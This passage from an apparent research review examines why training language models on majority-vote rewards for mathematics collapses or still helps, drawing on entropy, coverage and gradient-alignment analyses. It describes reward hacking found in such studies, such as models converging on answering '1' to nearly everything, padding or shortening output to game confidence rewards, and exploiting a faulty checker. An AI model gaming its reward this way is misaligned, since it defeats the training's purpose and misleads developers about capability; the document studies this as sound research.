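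$$\Delta b_k \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,a_i=k} A_i$$

The sum is positive if answer k won the vote and negative if it lost. If "1" gains more from the problems where it wins than it loses on the others, the model's general preference for "1" rises. This makes "1" more likely on every problem and helps it win more votes.

Once every rollout gives the same answer to every problem, the reward stops updating the model. Ye and colleagues also prove that a model close to this state moves back towards it, because any different answer loses the vote and gets a penalty. They do not prove that every run will reach this state. A model that has settled on the correct answer to each problem would be equally stable.

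The drift penalty may also lead the model to change mainly its final answer. The penalty adds up over tokens, so replacing a short answer incurs a much smaller penalty than rewriting the whole solution. That would explain the asymptote example, in which the final answer didn't match the correct algebra before it.

### The rise and fall of a long run

He and colleagues compared majority labels with gold labels on DAPO-17k. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with eight rollouts per problem and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, training on majority labels matched or beat training on gold labels. Later, the majority reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell. Token entropy also fell faster than it did with gold labels.

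They then tested whether better settings could prevent the decline:

| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Label accuracy became unstable |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |
| 64 updates per batch of 64 problems | Collapse within 20 steps |
| One update per batch of 64 problems | The most stable option |
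| Drift penalty with β = 0.005 | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps |

The number of updates per batch mattered greatly because the labels stay fixed until the model generates new rollouts. With 64 updates, the model keeps training on votes from an earlier version of itself. This resembles the large steps in the two-answer example, where a single vote can have a lasting effect.

Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that the settings determine when the model collapses, not whether it does. That is a reasonable reading of their runs on this model and dataset, though some of their other runs never collapsed.

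With a stronger starting model, accuracy can decline slowly instead of collapsing. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes through the MATH training set. Its accuracy on their validation problems rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%, slightly below where it started.

### The number of training problems

To isolate the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so training used each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and just over once on average in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

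Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 gave a similar result. The majority reward and the true reward both rose and levelled off, and accuracy improved on AIME 2024 as well.

Another of their comparisons is weaker evidence about the effect of training set size, because the larger sets also got more updates. They made one pass through each of four training sets and found clear reward hacking on the two largest, which have about 40,000 and 56,000 problems. With the default batch size of 64, one pass takes about 875 updates on the largest set and about 125 on the smallest.

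He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems teaches the model isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. They report a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. These figures are probably averages per token, which would add up to a considerable change over a solution of several hundred tokens. Measured over whole solutions, moving from an average vote share of 0.5 to full agreement requires a divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69. Figures as low as those reported would then be possible only if the model was nearly unanimous to begin with.

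### Why small runs count as safe

Zhou and colleagues found that training their 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 roughly halved its pass@16 on those problems. This seems to conflict with the claim that small runs are safe, but mostly because the groups measured different things.

He and colleagues track "reward accuracy", the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward equals the reward that a gold label would have given. In the earlier example with nine rollouts for a wrong majority answer, four correct rollouts and three stray mistakes, the two rewards match only for the stray mistakes. Reward accuracy is therefore 3/16, or 19%. (He and colleagues describe a correct minority rollout as appropriately rewarded, but their formula counts it as a mismatch.)

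Reward accuracy depends on how much the rollouts agree as well as on whether the label is correct. If 3 of 16 rollouts give a wrong majority answer and the other 13 give different wrong answers, reward accuracy is 81%, because those 13 correctly receive zero reward. As the rollouts converge on the wrong majority answer, reward accuracy falls to zero, although the label was wrong from the start.

He et al. define collapse as reward accuracy below 1% across the training set. Zhou et al.'s model ended up solving five of its 30 problems every time, so its reward accuracy couldn't be lower than about 17%. By this definition, the run didn't collapse. Its pass@16 fell, but its average accuracy rose.

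One of He and colleagues' own small runs would fail the formal test. They chose 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct and the majority reward was converging, so reward accuracy on those problems must have been approaching zero. They still count the run as a success because scores on other benchmarks improved. Wang and colleagues saw a collapse on AIME 2025 under similar conditions because they tested the model on the problems it had trained on.

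A small run is therefore "safe" in the sense that it is unlikely to ruin the model's average performance. It may still make the model settle on wrong answers to the training problems and lose solutions to other problems. The losses on AIME 2025 in Zhou and colleagues' run are hard to explain if training changed the model's behavior only on the training problems.

### Qwen and Llama

When a model settles on a wrong answer depends heavily on the starting model. He et al. used majority rewards to train two Qwen and two Llama models on DAPO-17k. Each pair had one base model and one that had already had supervised fine-tuning on worked responses.

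| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, fine-tuned | Improved at first, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |

In a wider comparison of 11 models, every Llama variant eventually collapsed. Among the Qwen models, those specialised in mathematics or strongly fine-tuned stayed stable, while the base and general instruction-tuned versions reached full agreement by step 180.

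Prior training may explain much of what He et al. see as a fundamental advantage for Qwen. The fine-tuned Qwen model had learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions, so its majority answers were probably correct more often. The models in the main comparison also differ in size, with some having 1.5 billion parameters and others 8 billion.

Both base models began with higher token entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but collapsed sooner, so high initial entropy didn't prevent collapse. Varied answers help only if the correct one is likely to win the majority vote.

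The effect of model size is less clear. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and that a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model stayed stable for about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels. Ye et al. report the opposite tendency, with weaker base models more prone to late collapse. The studies used different training sets, and a larger model may start with more accurate majority answers but also converge on them faster.

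### Does the pattern hold for code?

Evidence from programming is harder to interpret. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting requires another test of agreement, such as matching outputs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, responses grew longer in one label-free run and shorter in two others.

He and colleagues saw similar patterns in mathematics with rewards for confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced overly brief answers, while rewarding low entropy produced repetition. Majority voting declined more gradually and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. Label-free training can therefore narrow a model's output on code too, but we can't tell from response lengths whether a wrong majority was the cause.

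Training a model on majority-vote answers to mathematics problems doesn't necessarily harm its programming. After Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way, its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 4.6% to 14.3%. But the higher score may come from a checkpoint before the collapse, so it may not reflect how well the model programmed once it was answering "1" to everything.

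## Is the vote to blame, or reinforcement learning itself?

Both the vote and reinforcement learning itself contribute to entropy collapse. Training with gold labels also tends to lower entropy, and in many runs it reduces coverage, the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Unlike gold labels, majority voting reinforces a wrong answer whenever that answer wins the vote. In direct comparisons, voting tends to lower entropy faster and leave somewhat less coverage than gold labels. The difference in coverage is small early in training, and there is little evidence from long runs.

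### Gold labels can narrow a model too

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with gold rewards on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

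Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. After training, there were also more problems that the model almost always solved and more that it never solved. Zhou and colleagues' majority-vote runs on AIME 2024 ended in an extreme version of the same pattern.

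Much of the loss seems to come from training for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs with gold rewards. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By then, most of the training was on problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

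They argue that a problem solved at least once in eight attempts has almost nothing left to gain in pass@256. This holds for most such problems, but not all. A success rate of 1/8 gives a pass@256 of nearly 100%, but a single success can also be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

The same study found that training with gold rewards also made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When Yuan and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. GRPO would give no gradient on those problems, so the training presumably used the raw reward of −1 for each wrong rollout, which makes all the sampled wrong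 answers less likely. A majority vote would instead reinforce the most common wrong answer.

Other replies to Yue and colleagues focus on the choice of tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@k to the model forgetting easier problems. This matters less on unfamiliar, difficult tasks, where the starting model solved little and long training with gold rewards can widen coverage. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of ProRL similarly argue that earlier experiments covered too few domains and stopped too soon.

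Gold rewards can also reduce the variety of reasoning. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped solutions to 50 training problems by their sequences of logical steps. Training compressed the solutions into a few rigid patterns, though not into just one. The loss of rare reasoning paths therefore does not by itself show that majority voting caused it.

### Where the two labels differ

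When the majority answer is correct, majority voting gives each rollout the same reward and advantage as gold labels would. Any difference between the two methods must therefore start with problems where the majority is wrong, although shared weights can spread the effects to other problems. If a model drops a rare method on a problem with a correct majority, gold labels would have given the same update for that problem.

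When the majority answer is wrong but some rollouts are correct, gold labels reinforce the correct rollouts and the vote penalises them. When no rollout is correct, usually only the vote produces an update. In the first batch that Wilson and colleagues examined, only 164 of 256 problems gave a gradient with gold labels, and over the full batch the vote's gradient was 1.62 times as large as the gold-label gradient.

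That difference may help explain why He and colleagues saw token entropy fall faster with majority labels than with gold labels in otherwise matching runs. The vote acts on more problems, and it always favours the most common answer in the sample. But they compared the runs at the same number of updates, and they show the entropy gap only as curves for one model. Comparing the runs at the same vote share would show whether voting removes more entropy for a given amount of agreement or just reaches agreement sooner.

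Training with gold labels can also bring token entropy close to zero, as in Jin and colleagues' standard GRPO run, where it ended at 0.018. Gold labels and majority votes should differ most in their effect on answer entropy, since gold labels allow answers to converge only on the correct one. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that the average number of distinct answers per problem approached one under voting but stayed substantially higher with gold labels.

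### Coverage with each kind of label

Chen and colleagues (JURY-RL) trained the same three models with gold labels, majority votes and two rewards for confidence. The table gives average pass@1 / pass@k in percent over five mathematics benchmarks, with k = 16 for both AIME sets, 8 for AMC and 4 for MATH-500 and GSM8K.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
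| None | 27.2 / 49.6 | 27.6 / 46.3 | 29.7 / 56.8 |
| Gold label | 38.7 / 55.4 | 32.0 / 45.5 | 48.4 / 62.5 |
| Majority vote | 34.9 / 52.5 | 31.4 / 42.2 | 43.1 / 61.5 |
| Low entropy | 37.3 / 54.9 | 26.0 / 42.8 | 44.2 / 62.6 |
| Self-certainty | 33.0 / 55.2 | 27.4 / 42.1 | 44.0 / 60.3 |

Voting gave lower pass@k than gold labels on all three models. On the Llama model, gold labels lowered coverage by 0.8 points and voting lowered it by 4.1, so most of the loss seems to come from the vote. However, the gap between gold labels and voting on Llama comes mainly from only seven competition problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two AIME scores are identical, and nearly all of the gap comes from four AMC problems.

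Wilson and colleagues found almost no difference in coverage between their paired runs. After ten training steps, they tested two runs with each kind of label on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems.

| Run | maj@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, first seed | 54.5% | 85.8% |
| Majority vote, second seed | 53.7% | 86.6% |
| Gold label, first seed | 58.5% | 84.3% |
| Gold label, second seed | 59.5% | 86.6% |

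After ten steps, models trained on gold labels and models trained on majority-vote labels solved about the same number of problems at least once in 64 attempts. Their average pass@64 differed by about one problem, while the two gold runs differed from each other by three. But gold training more often made the correct answer the most common one, so its majority accuracy was about five points higher.

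If the vote does harm coverage, losses should appear in this order. In the earlier worked example, the correct answer's probability had to fall from 30% to well below 10% before pass@16 dropped much, and pass@64 would drop later still. So coverage could be equal after ten steps and still differ greatly after several hundred. Wilson and colleagues' main runs lasted 26 steps.

They used neither a drift penalty nor an entropy bonus, so neither one could have hidden a difference. Leaving out the drift penalty also makes the runs harder to compare with those of Chen and colleagues, who used a small one. The penalty's effect on coverage is hard to predict. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001 to training with gold labels, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably.

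In Wilson and colleagues' vote run, token entropy rose sharply after step 15, the opposite of entropy collapse. They don't analyse the rise or report whether entropy also rose with gold labels. But the gold run did become less orderly over the same period. Its share of readable final answers fell from 84% to 75%, then to 68% by step 26, according to their appendix. The disordered text may therefore come from the shared training settings and have little to do with the vote.

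Agreement also increased in the gold run, where the majority's share of readable answers rose from 38% at the first step to 55% at step 26. Yet the majority was correct on only 32–40% of problems throughout. Rising agreement alone is therefore a poor sign that voting has caused harm. A better sign is the gap between the share of rollouts that match the majority and the share that are correct, which grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the vote run but stayed at 9–10 in the gold run.

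### Is low entropy a cause or a consequence?

Some researchers blame falling entropy for the eventual failure of label-free training. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that when training lowers entropy, the model uses fewer transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words often appear where a model is uncertain, and they introduce a correction or a further step. With fewer of them, the model explores fewer alternatives and settles too early on its first idea.

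They tested this with rewards for confidence and left majority voting for later work. In most of their runs on base models, accuracy improved for about 20 updates and then declined. They sorted one model's answers to MATH-500 by correctness and by whether the answer was in the required format:

| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 260 | 31 | 291 |
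| After 20 updates | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| After 40 updates | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A checker that requires the right format would record a gain of 28 problems after 20 updates, even though the model solved no more problems than before. Performance did decline by update 40, but by less than Zhang and colleagues state. They report 235 correct answers at that point, but in their own breakdown 235 is the number of wrong answers.

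Transitional words did become rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, their frequency fell steadily from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. In Qwen3-4B's, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 updates and then hardly changed, so this drop can't easily explain a decline that begins after update 20. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its stronger mathematical knowledge. If so, the effect of low entropy depends on whether the model's first idea is usually right.

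Confidence rewards are also a problematic way to test the effect of entropy. A reward for low token entropy rises by definition when entropy falls, whether or not low entropy causes the damage. With majority voting, token entropy falls as a side effect.

He et al. reply that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine the outcome. In their majority-vote runs, base models started with higher token entropy than fine-tuned models from the same family but collapsed sooner. They argue that the base models should have done better if high entropy protected reasoning.

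The observation is useful but doesn't refute the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues make a claim about what happens to one model as its entropy falls, while He and colleagues compare different models at the start of training. The fine-tuned models' majority answers were probably also correct more often. Even if falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening, it can still cause harm of its own.

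Zhang and colleagues varied the starting entropy within one model family by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Models with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved considerably, while those at 0.436 or less barely did. But mixing the weights changes much besides entropy. For example, the instruction-tuned model already follows formatting rules, so it has less to gain from the early improvement in format.

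Comparing training on gold rewards with training on majority votes gives stronger evidence against entropy as the main cause. For gold rewards, Cui and colleagues fitted the relation R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants, so performance rises as entropy falls. In He and colleagues' long majority-vote runs, entropy also fell, but accuracy eventually fell with it. A fall in entropy can therefore accompany improvement or decline, depending on which answers become more likely.

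*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that sharpening helps on easy problems, but that entropy must be preserved on problems at the edge of a model's ability. An average over all problems therefore can't show whether a loss of entropy is useful or harmful.

Yue and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to an intervention. They trained a model with gold rewards, then raised its sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the untrained model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the untrained model's. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the loss of coverage but doesn't fully explain it.

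Even this test may understate the role of entropy, because raising the temperature doesn't restore entropy where training removed it. Consider a model that chooses between two options at each step. If training has cut its chance of starting a useful method from 10% to 0.01%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 brings that chance back to only 0.2%. The same change raises the chance of error on a token from 0.1% to about 1%. In a calculation with 100 such tokens, the chance of getting them all right falls from 90% to 37%.

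### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would control entropy during training. Researchers could train one model with gold labels and another with majority votes, using the same starting model and problems, and record how entropy changes in each run. They could then repeat both runs, adjusting an entropy bonus so that each follows the entropy curve first recorded with the other kind of label.

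If low entropy causes the loss of coverage, the two low-entropy runs should lose about equally, whatever their labels. If wrong labels cause it, the two vote runs should lose about equally, whatever their entropy. A mixed result would show how much each contributes.

The runs would need to last well past the point where majority voting normally fails, with several seeds per condition. It would help to score problems with correct and wrong initial majorities separately, since only the second group gets different labels. An entropy bonus may encourage useless variation in wording, so the test would be worth repeating with another way of controlling entropy. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

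### How rewards for confidence fail

Comparing voting with label-free rewards that don't use a vote can also show what is specific to voting. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting and with four rewards for confidence, after tuning each one's settings separately.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
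| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens on average | Repetition |
| Sequence probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has probability 0.95, a 100-token solution has a total probability of 0.6% and a 50-token solution 7.7%. The shorter one earns 13 times the reward even though its tokens are no more probable. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but rewards padding. Adding 300 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each to a 100-token solution can lower its average entropy from 0.40 to 0.11.

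Majority voting counts only final answers, so neither trick directly increases the reward. Its own weakness is that rollouts can all receive the full reward by agreeing on an answer unrelated to the question, as when Ye and colleagues' model answered "1" to almost everything.

Several findings that seem specific to voting also apply to rewards for confidence. Using 16 or more rollouts per problem made training collapse sooner when the reward was based on token entropy, average log-probability or sequence probability, as it did with majority voting. He and colleagues attribute the effect under voting to more rollouts strengthening the majority signal, but that can't explain it for rewards that don't use a vote. Making many updates on each batch also sped up collapse under these three rewards, and a drift penalty again made little difference.

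Self-certainty was the exception, staying stable across different numbers of rollouts and updates per batch, but it also improved the model less. In Chen and colleagues' runs, however, accuracy under both self-certainty and low-entropy rewards rose at first and then collapsed, while voting was noisy but held up better. The benchmark scores in their table probably come from before the collapse.

The disagreement may come from different definitions of self-certainty. He and colleagues calculate it over the whole response. Chen and colleagues, according to their appendix, use only the tokens of the final answer, so the model has far fewer tokens to become confident about.

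On the Llama model, both confidence rewards lowered pass@k about as much as voting did, so the loss of coverage is not specific to voting, even among label-free methods. Voting also raised pass@1 by almost four points, while neither confidence reward raised it. Wilson and colleagues likewise found that on two instruction-tuned Llama models, updates from voting pointed in nearly the same direction as gold updates, while updates from a self-certainty reward agreed less well.

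## How can training on wrong votes still improve a model?

Training on wrong votes can improve a model because each update combines many problems and changes weights that all of them share. If the wrong labels push those weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the useful part of the update adds up. This cancellation works best in short runs on large batches of new problems. It is weaker when the same problems are repeated many times, and it fails when many problems share the same error. Part of the gain may also depend little on the votes, since some models improve even with random rewards.

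### What the single-problem account misses

If a model trained on each problem separately, voting could only make it settle on an answer it already gave, usually its favourite. Its accuracy could then hardly exceed that of its initial majority vote. But as Wilson and colleagues point out, TTRL improved the majority vote itself: for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maj@64 on MATH-500 went from 66.4% to 85.2%. Single attempts after TTRL also beat the starting model's vote, even when He and colleagues took that vote over 1,024 attempts. The trained 7B model scored 68.1% and the vote 50.8%. (They name the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the score after training is identical to the one that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

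Gains on problems outside the training set are even harder to explain by looking at each problem separately. Wilson and colleagues compared a model's majority answers on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 before and after 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of those (19.7%) and made only three of the 68 right answers wrong (4.4%). Resampling the trained model without further training turned 7.3% of wrong majorities right and 12.7% of right ones wrong, so random variation between samples is unlikely to explain the improvement.

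### How much a problem affects itself

GRPO adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch and applies the sum to one set of weights. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a problem's output came from that problem's own gradient:

| Model | 8 problems per batch | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.81% | 3.37% | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.36% | 0.86% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
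| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.74% | 25.69% | 0.83% | – |

These percentages understate a problem's influence on itself, because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. When Wilson and colleagues made the step ten times smaller, the change became about a hundred times smaller. A share of 0.38% therefore corresponds to a push about 6% as large as the whole batch's, and 0.83% to one about 9% as large, so the other problems still have most of the influence.

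In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct rollout. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update and each problem's gold gradient, which is the gradient its correct label would give (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). On average, the other problems in the batch contributed +0.075 to this cosine, and the problem's own wrong label contributed +0.007.

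That second number should be negative if rollouts with the wrong majority answer have nothing in common with correct ones, because the vote penalises the rollouts that a gold label would reward. A positive value means that the two groups resemble each other in some useful way. One likely resemblance is that both end in a readable answer. At the first step, a third of the model's rollouts didn't, and neither the vote nor a gold label rewards those.

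### Shrinkage and misdirection

To find out what wrong labels do to a whole batch, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}$$

The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and $R_\perp$ is its length relative to the gold update. The cosine between the two updates is then

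$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}},G_{\text{gold}})=\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}}$$

As long as β is below 1, shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection changes the update's direction. At the start of training, β was −0.055 and $R_\perp$ was 0.428, which gives a cosine of 0.927, or an angle of about 22 degrees.

Misdirection depends on how the errors from different problems add up. For B vectors with root-mean-square length s and average alignment ρ, Proposition 1 states that

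$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2=B\,s^2\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)$$

If the vectors point in unrelated directions, ρ is zero and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of B, as in a random walk. If they share a direction, the shared part of the sum grows in proportion to B and becomes larger than the rest once B passes about 1/ρ.

Proposition 2 applies this to both the errors and the gold gradients. Let ε be the fraction of problems with a wrong majority. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and alignment of their misdirected errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the same quantities for the gold gradients:

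$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and the gold alignment is 0.02, close to a value Wilson and colleagues measured. The table gives $R_\perp$ for unrelated errors and for errors as well aligned as the gold gradients.

| Problems per batch | Unrelated errors | Aligned errors |
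|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors even when half the labels are wrong, but it cannot reduce aligned errors below $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.5 here.

The proposition doesn't limit how much labels can shrink the update, and labels of similar accuracy can differ greatly in this respect. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the same rollouts with the untrained model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of problems, against 35% for the current model's votes, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current votes. This fits the earlier finding that training collapses sooner when it makes many updates on one batch of votes.

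### Comparing the updates

Wilson and colleagues computed a gradient for every rollout and compressed it into a "sketch" of 65,536 numbers that roughly preserves the angles between gradients. A GRPO update is a weighted sum of these gradients, and the reward determines only the weights, so the same sketches show what the update would have been under any reward without sampling new rollouts.

Even two gold updates aren't parallel if they come from different problems. On five Qwen and Llama models, the cosine between gold updates from two halves of a batch ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. To correct for this noise, Wilson and colleagues calculated

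$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y is the cosine between the two gold updates, and Z is the cosine between the two vote updates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X was 0.399 and Y was 0.438, so the vote seems to fall short. But Z was only 0.362, and the square root of YZ is about 0.40, so noise accounts for the whole gap.

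The corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models, with 1 inside every confidence interval. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct extends down to 0.92, which would allow an angle of 23 degrees. A corrected cosine of 1 describes the average update over an unlimited number of problems. The update from an actual batch is still misdirected, as the 22-degree angle shows.

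The main comparison covers only problems with both correct and incorrect rollouts, because gold labels give no gradient on the rest. When Wilson and colleagues added the other problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still compatible with 1, but $R_\perp$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote update over the full batch was 1.62 times as long as the gold update, which implies that the vote moved the model 1.44 times as far in the gold direction as gold labels did, up from 1.06 in the main comparison.

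That extra movement came entirely from problems on which every rollout was wrong. This is the most direct evidence that a wrong vote can itself move a model in a useful direction, though the benefit may come from general habits such as giving a readable answer.

### Error structure matters more than error rate

Gold gradients from different problems had an average cosine of 0.022 when the majority was right and 0.007 when it was wrong. The errors that voting introduced had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as with a random reward. Even a cosine of 0.022 matters in a large batch, because the shared part of the gold gradients outweighs the rest after about 45 problems. The voting errors have no measurable shared part that could accumulate in this way.

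Random mistakes in gold labels should behave the same way. Suppose each reward r, which is either 0 or 1, flips with probability ε. Its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε. If 20% of rewards flip, the expected update points in the same direction but is 60% as long.

Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them for the longest correct rollouts and the shortest incorrect ones. The second method favoured short solutions on every problem. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

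| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping 30% of rewards preserves the direction of the update, but flipping 30% of them by length would move training slightly away from the gold direction.

Training runs with faulty answer checkers support the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the effect of an error depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger it. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python". Random errors can also do serious harm, as when Llama-3.1-8B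 collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although the formula predicts only a weaker update.

The alignment between errors doesn't fully determine how much they turn the update. A learned reward model's errors were more strongly aligned than the length rule's (0.054 against 0.043), yet its corrected cosine was 0.982. If the shared error lies mostly along the gold direction, it changes the size of the update but hardly changes its direction.

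Voting also gets the reward right more often than it gets the label right. In the Qwen3-1.7B-Base test, it gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar gap at the start of a TTRL run, when 37% of the labels were right but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong rollouts gave a different answer from the wrong majority, so they were still correctly marked wrong.

Misdirection can fall even as wrong majorities become more common. Wilson and colleagues tested the starting model and the step-20 model on the same 256 problems. Among the problems with a gold gradient, wrong majorities rose from 41 of 125 to 81 of 165, but $R_\perp$ fell from 0.48 to 0.24.

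### Gains when nearly every label is wrong

He et al. found improvements in settings where errors had little chance to cancel out. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On each problem, the most confident rollout was usually wrong, but the model's greedy answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right.

With one problem per batch, errors on other problems could not cancel out, so something in the update itself must have carried over. The two test problems were also favourable choices. They were the two on which direct training had corrected a wrong answer in He and colleagues' earlier experiment, so the model may already have been close to solving them.

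Majority voting also raised scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems with wrong majorities, although only one or two labels were right even in the early steps. Each update covered all 32 problems, which is too few for unrelated errors to cancel out much. With the gold alignment of 0.007 that Wilson and colleagues measured on wrong-majority problems, a batch of 32 would reduce the misdirection from these errors by only about 9%. Later batches would not bring different errors, because they contained the same problems.

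Training on wrong answers might still produce these gains by teaching a model to finish its solutions, state the answer clearly, or more consistently use a method it already knows.

### Do the votes matter at all?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the gain on MATH-500:

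| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold label | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Training this model on majority votes raised its score by fewer than six points more than training it on random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to clipping, which can favour behaviour that was already likely. One such behaviour, writing out code as part of the reasoning without running it, rose in frequency from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

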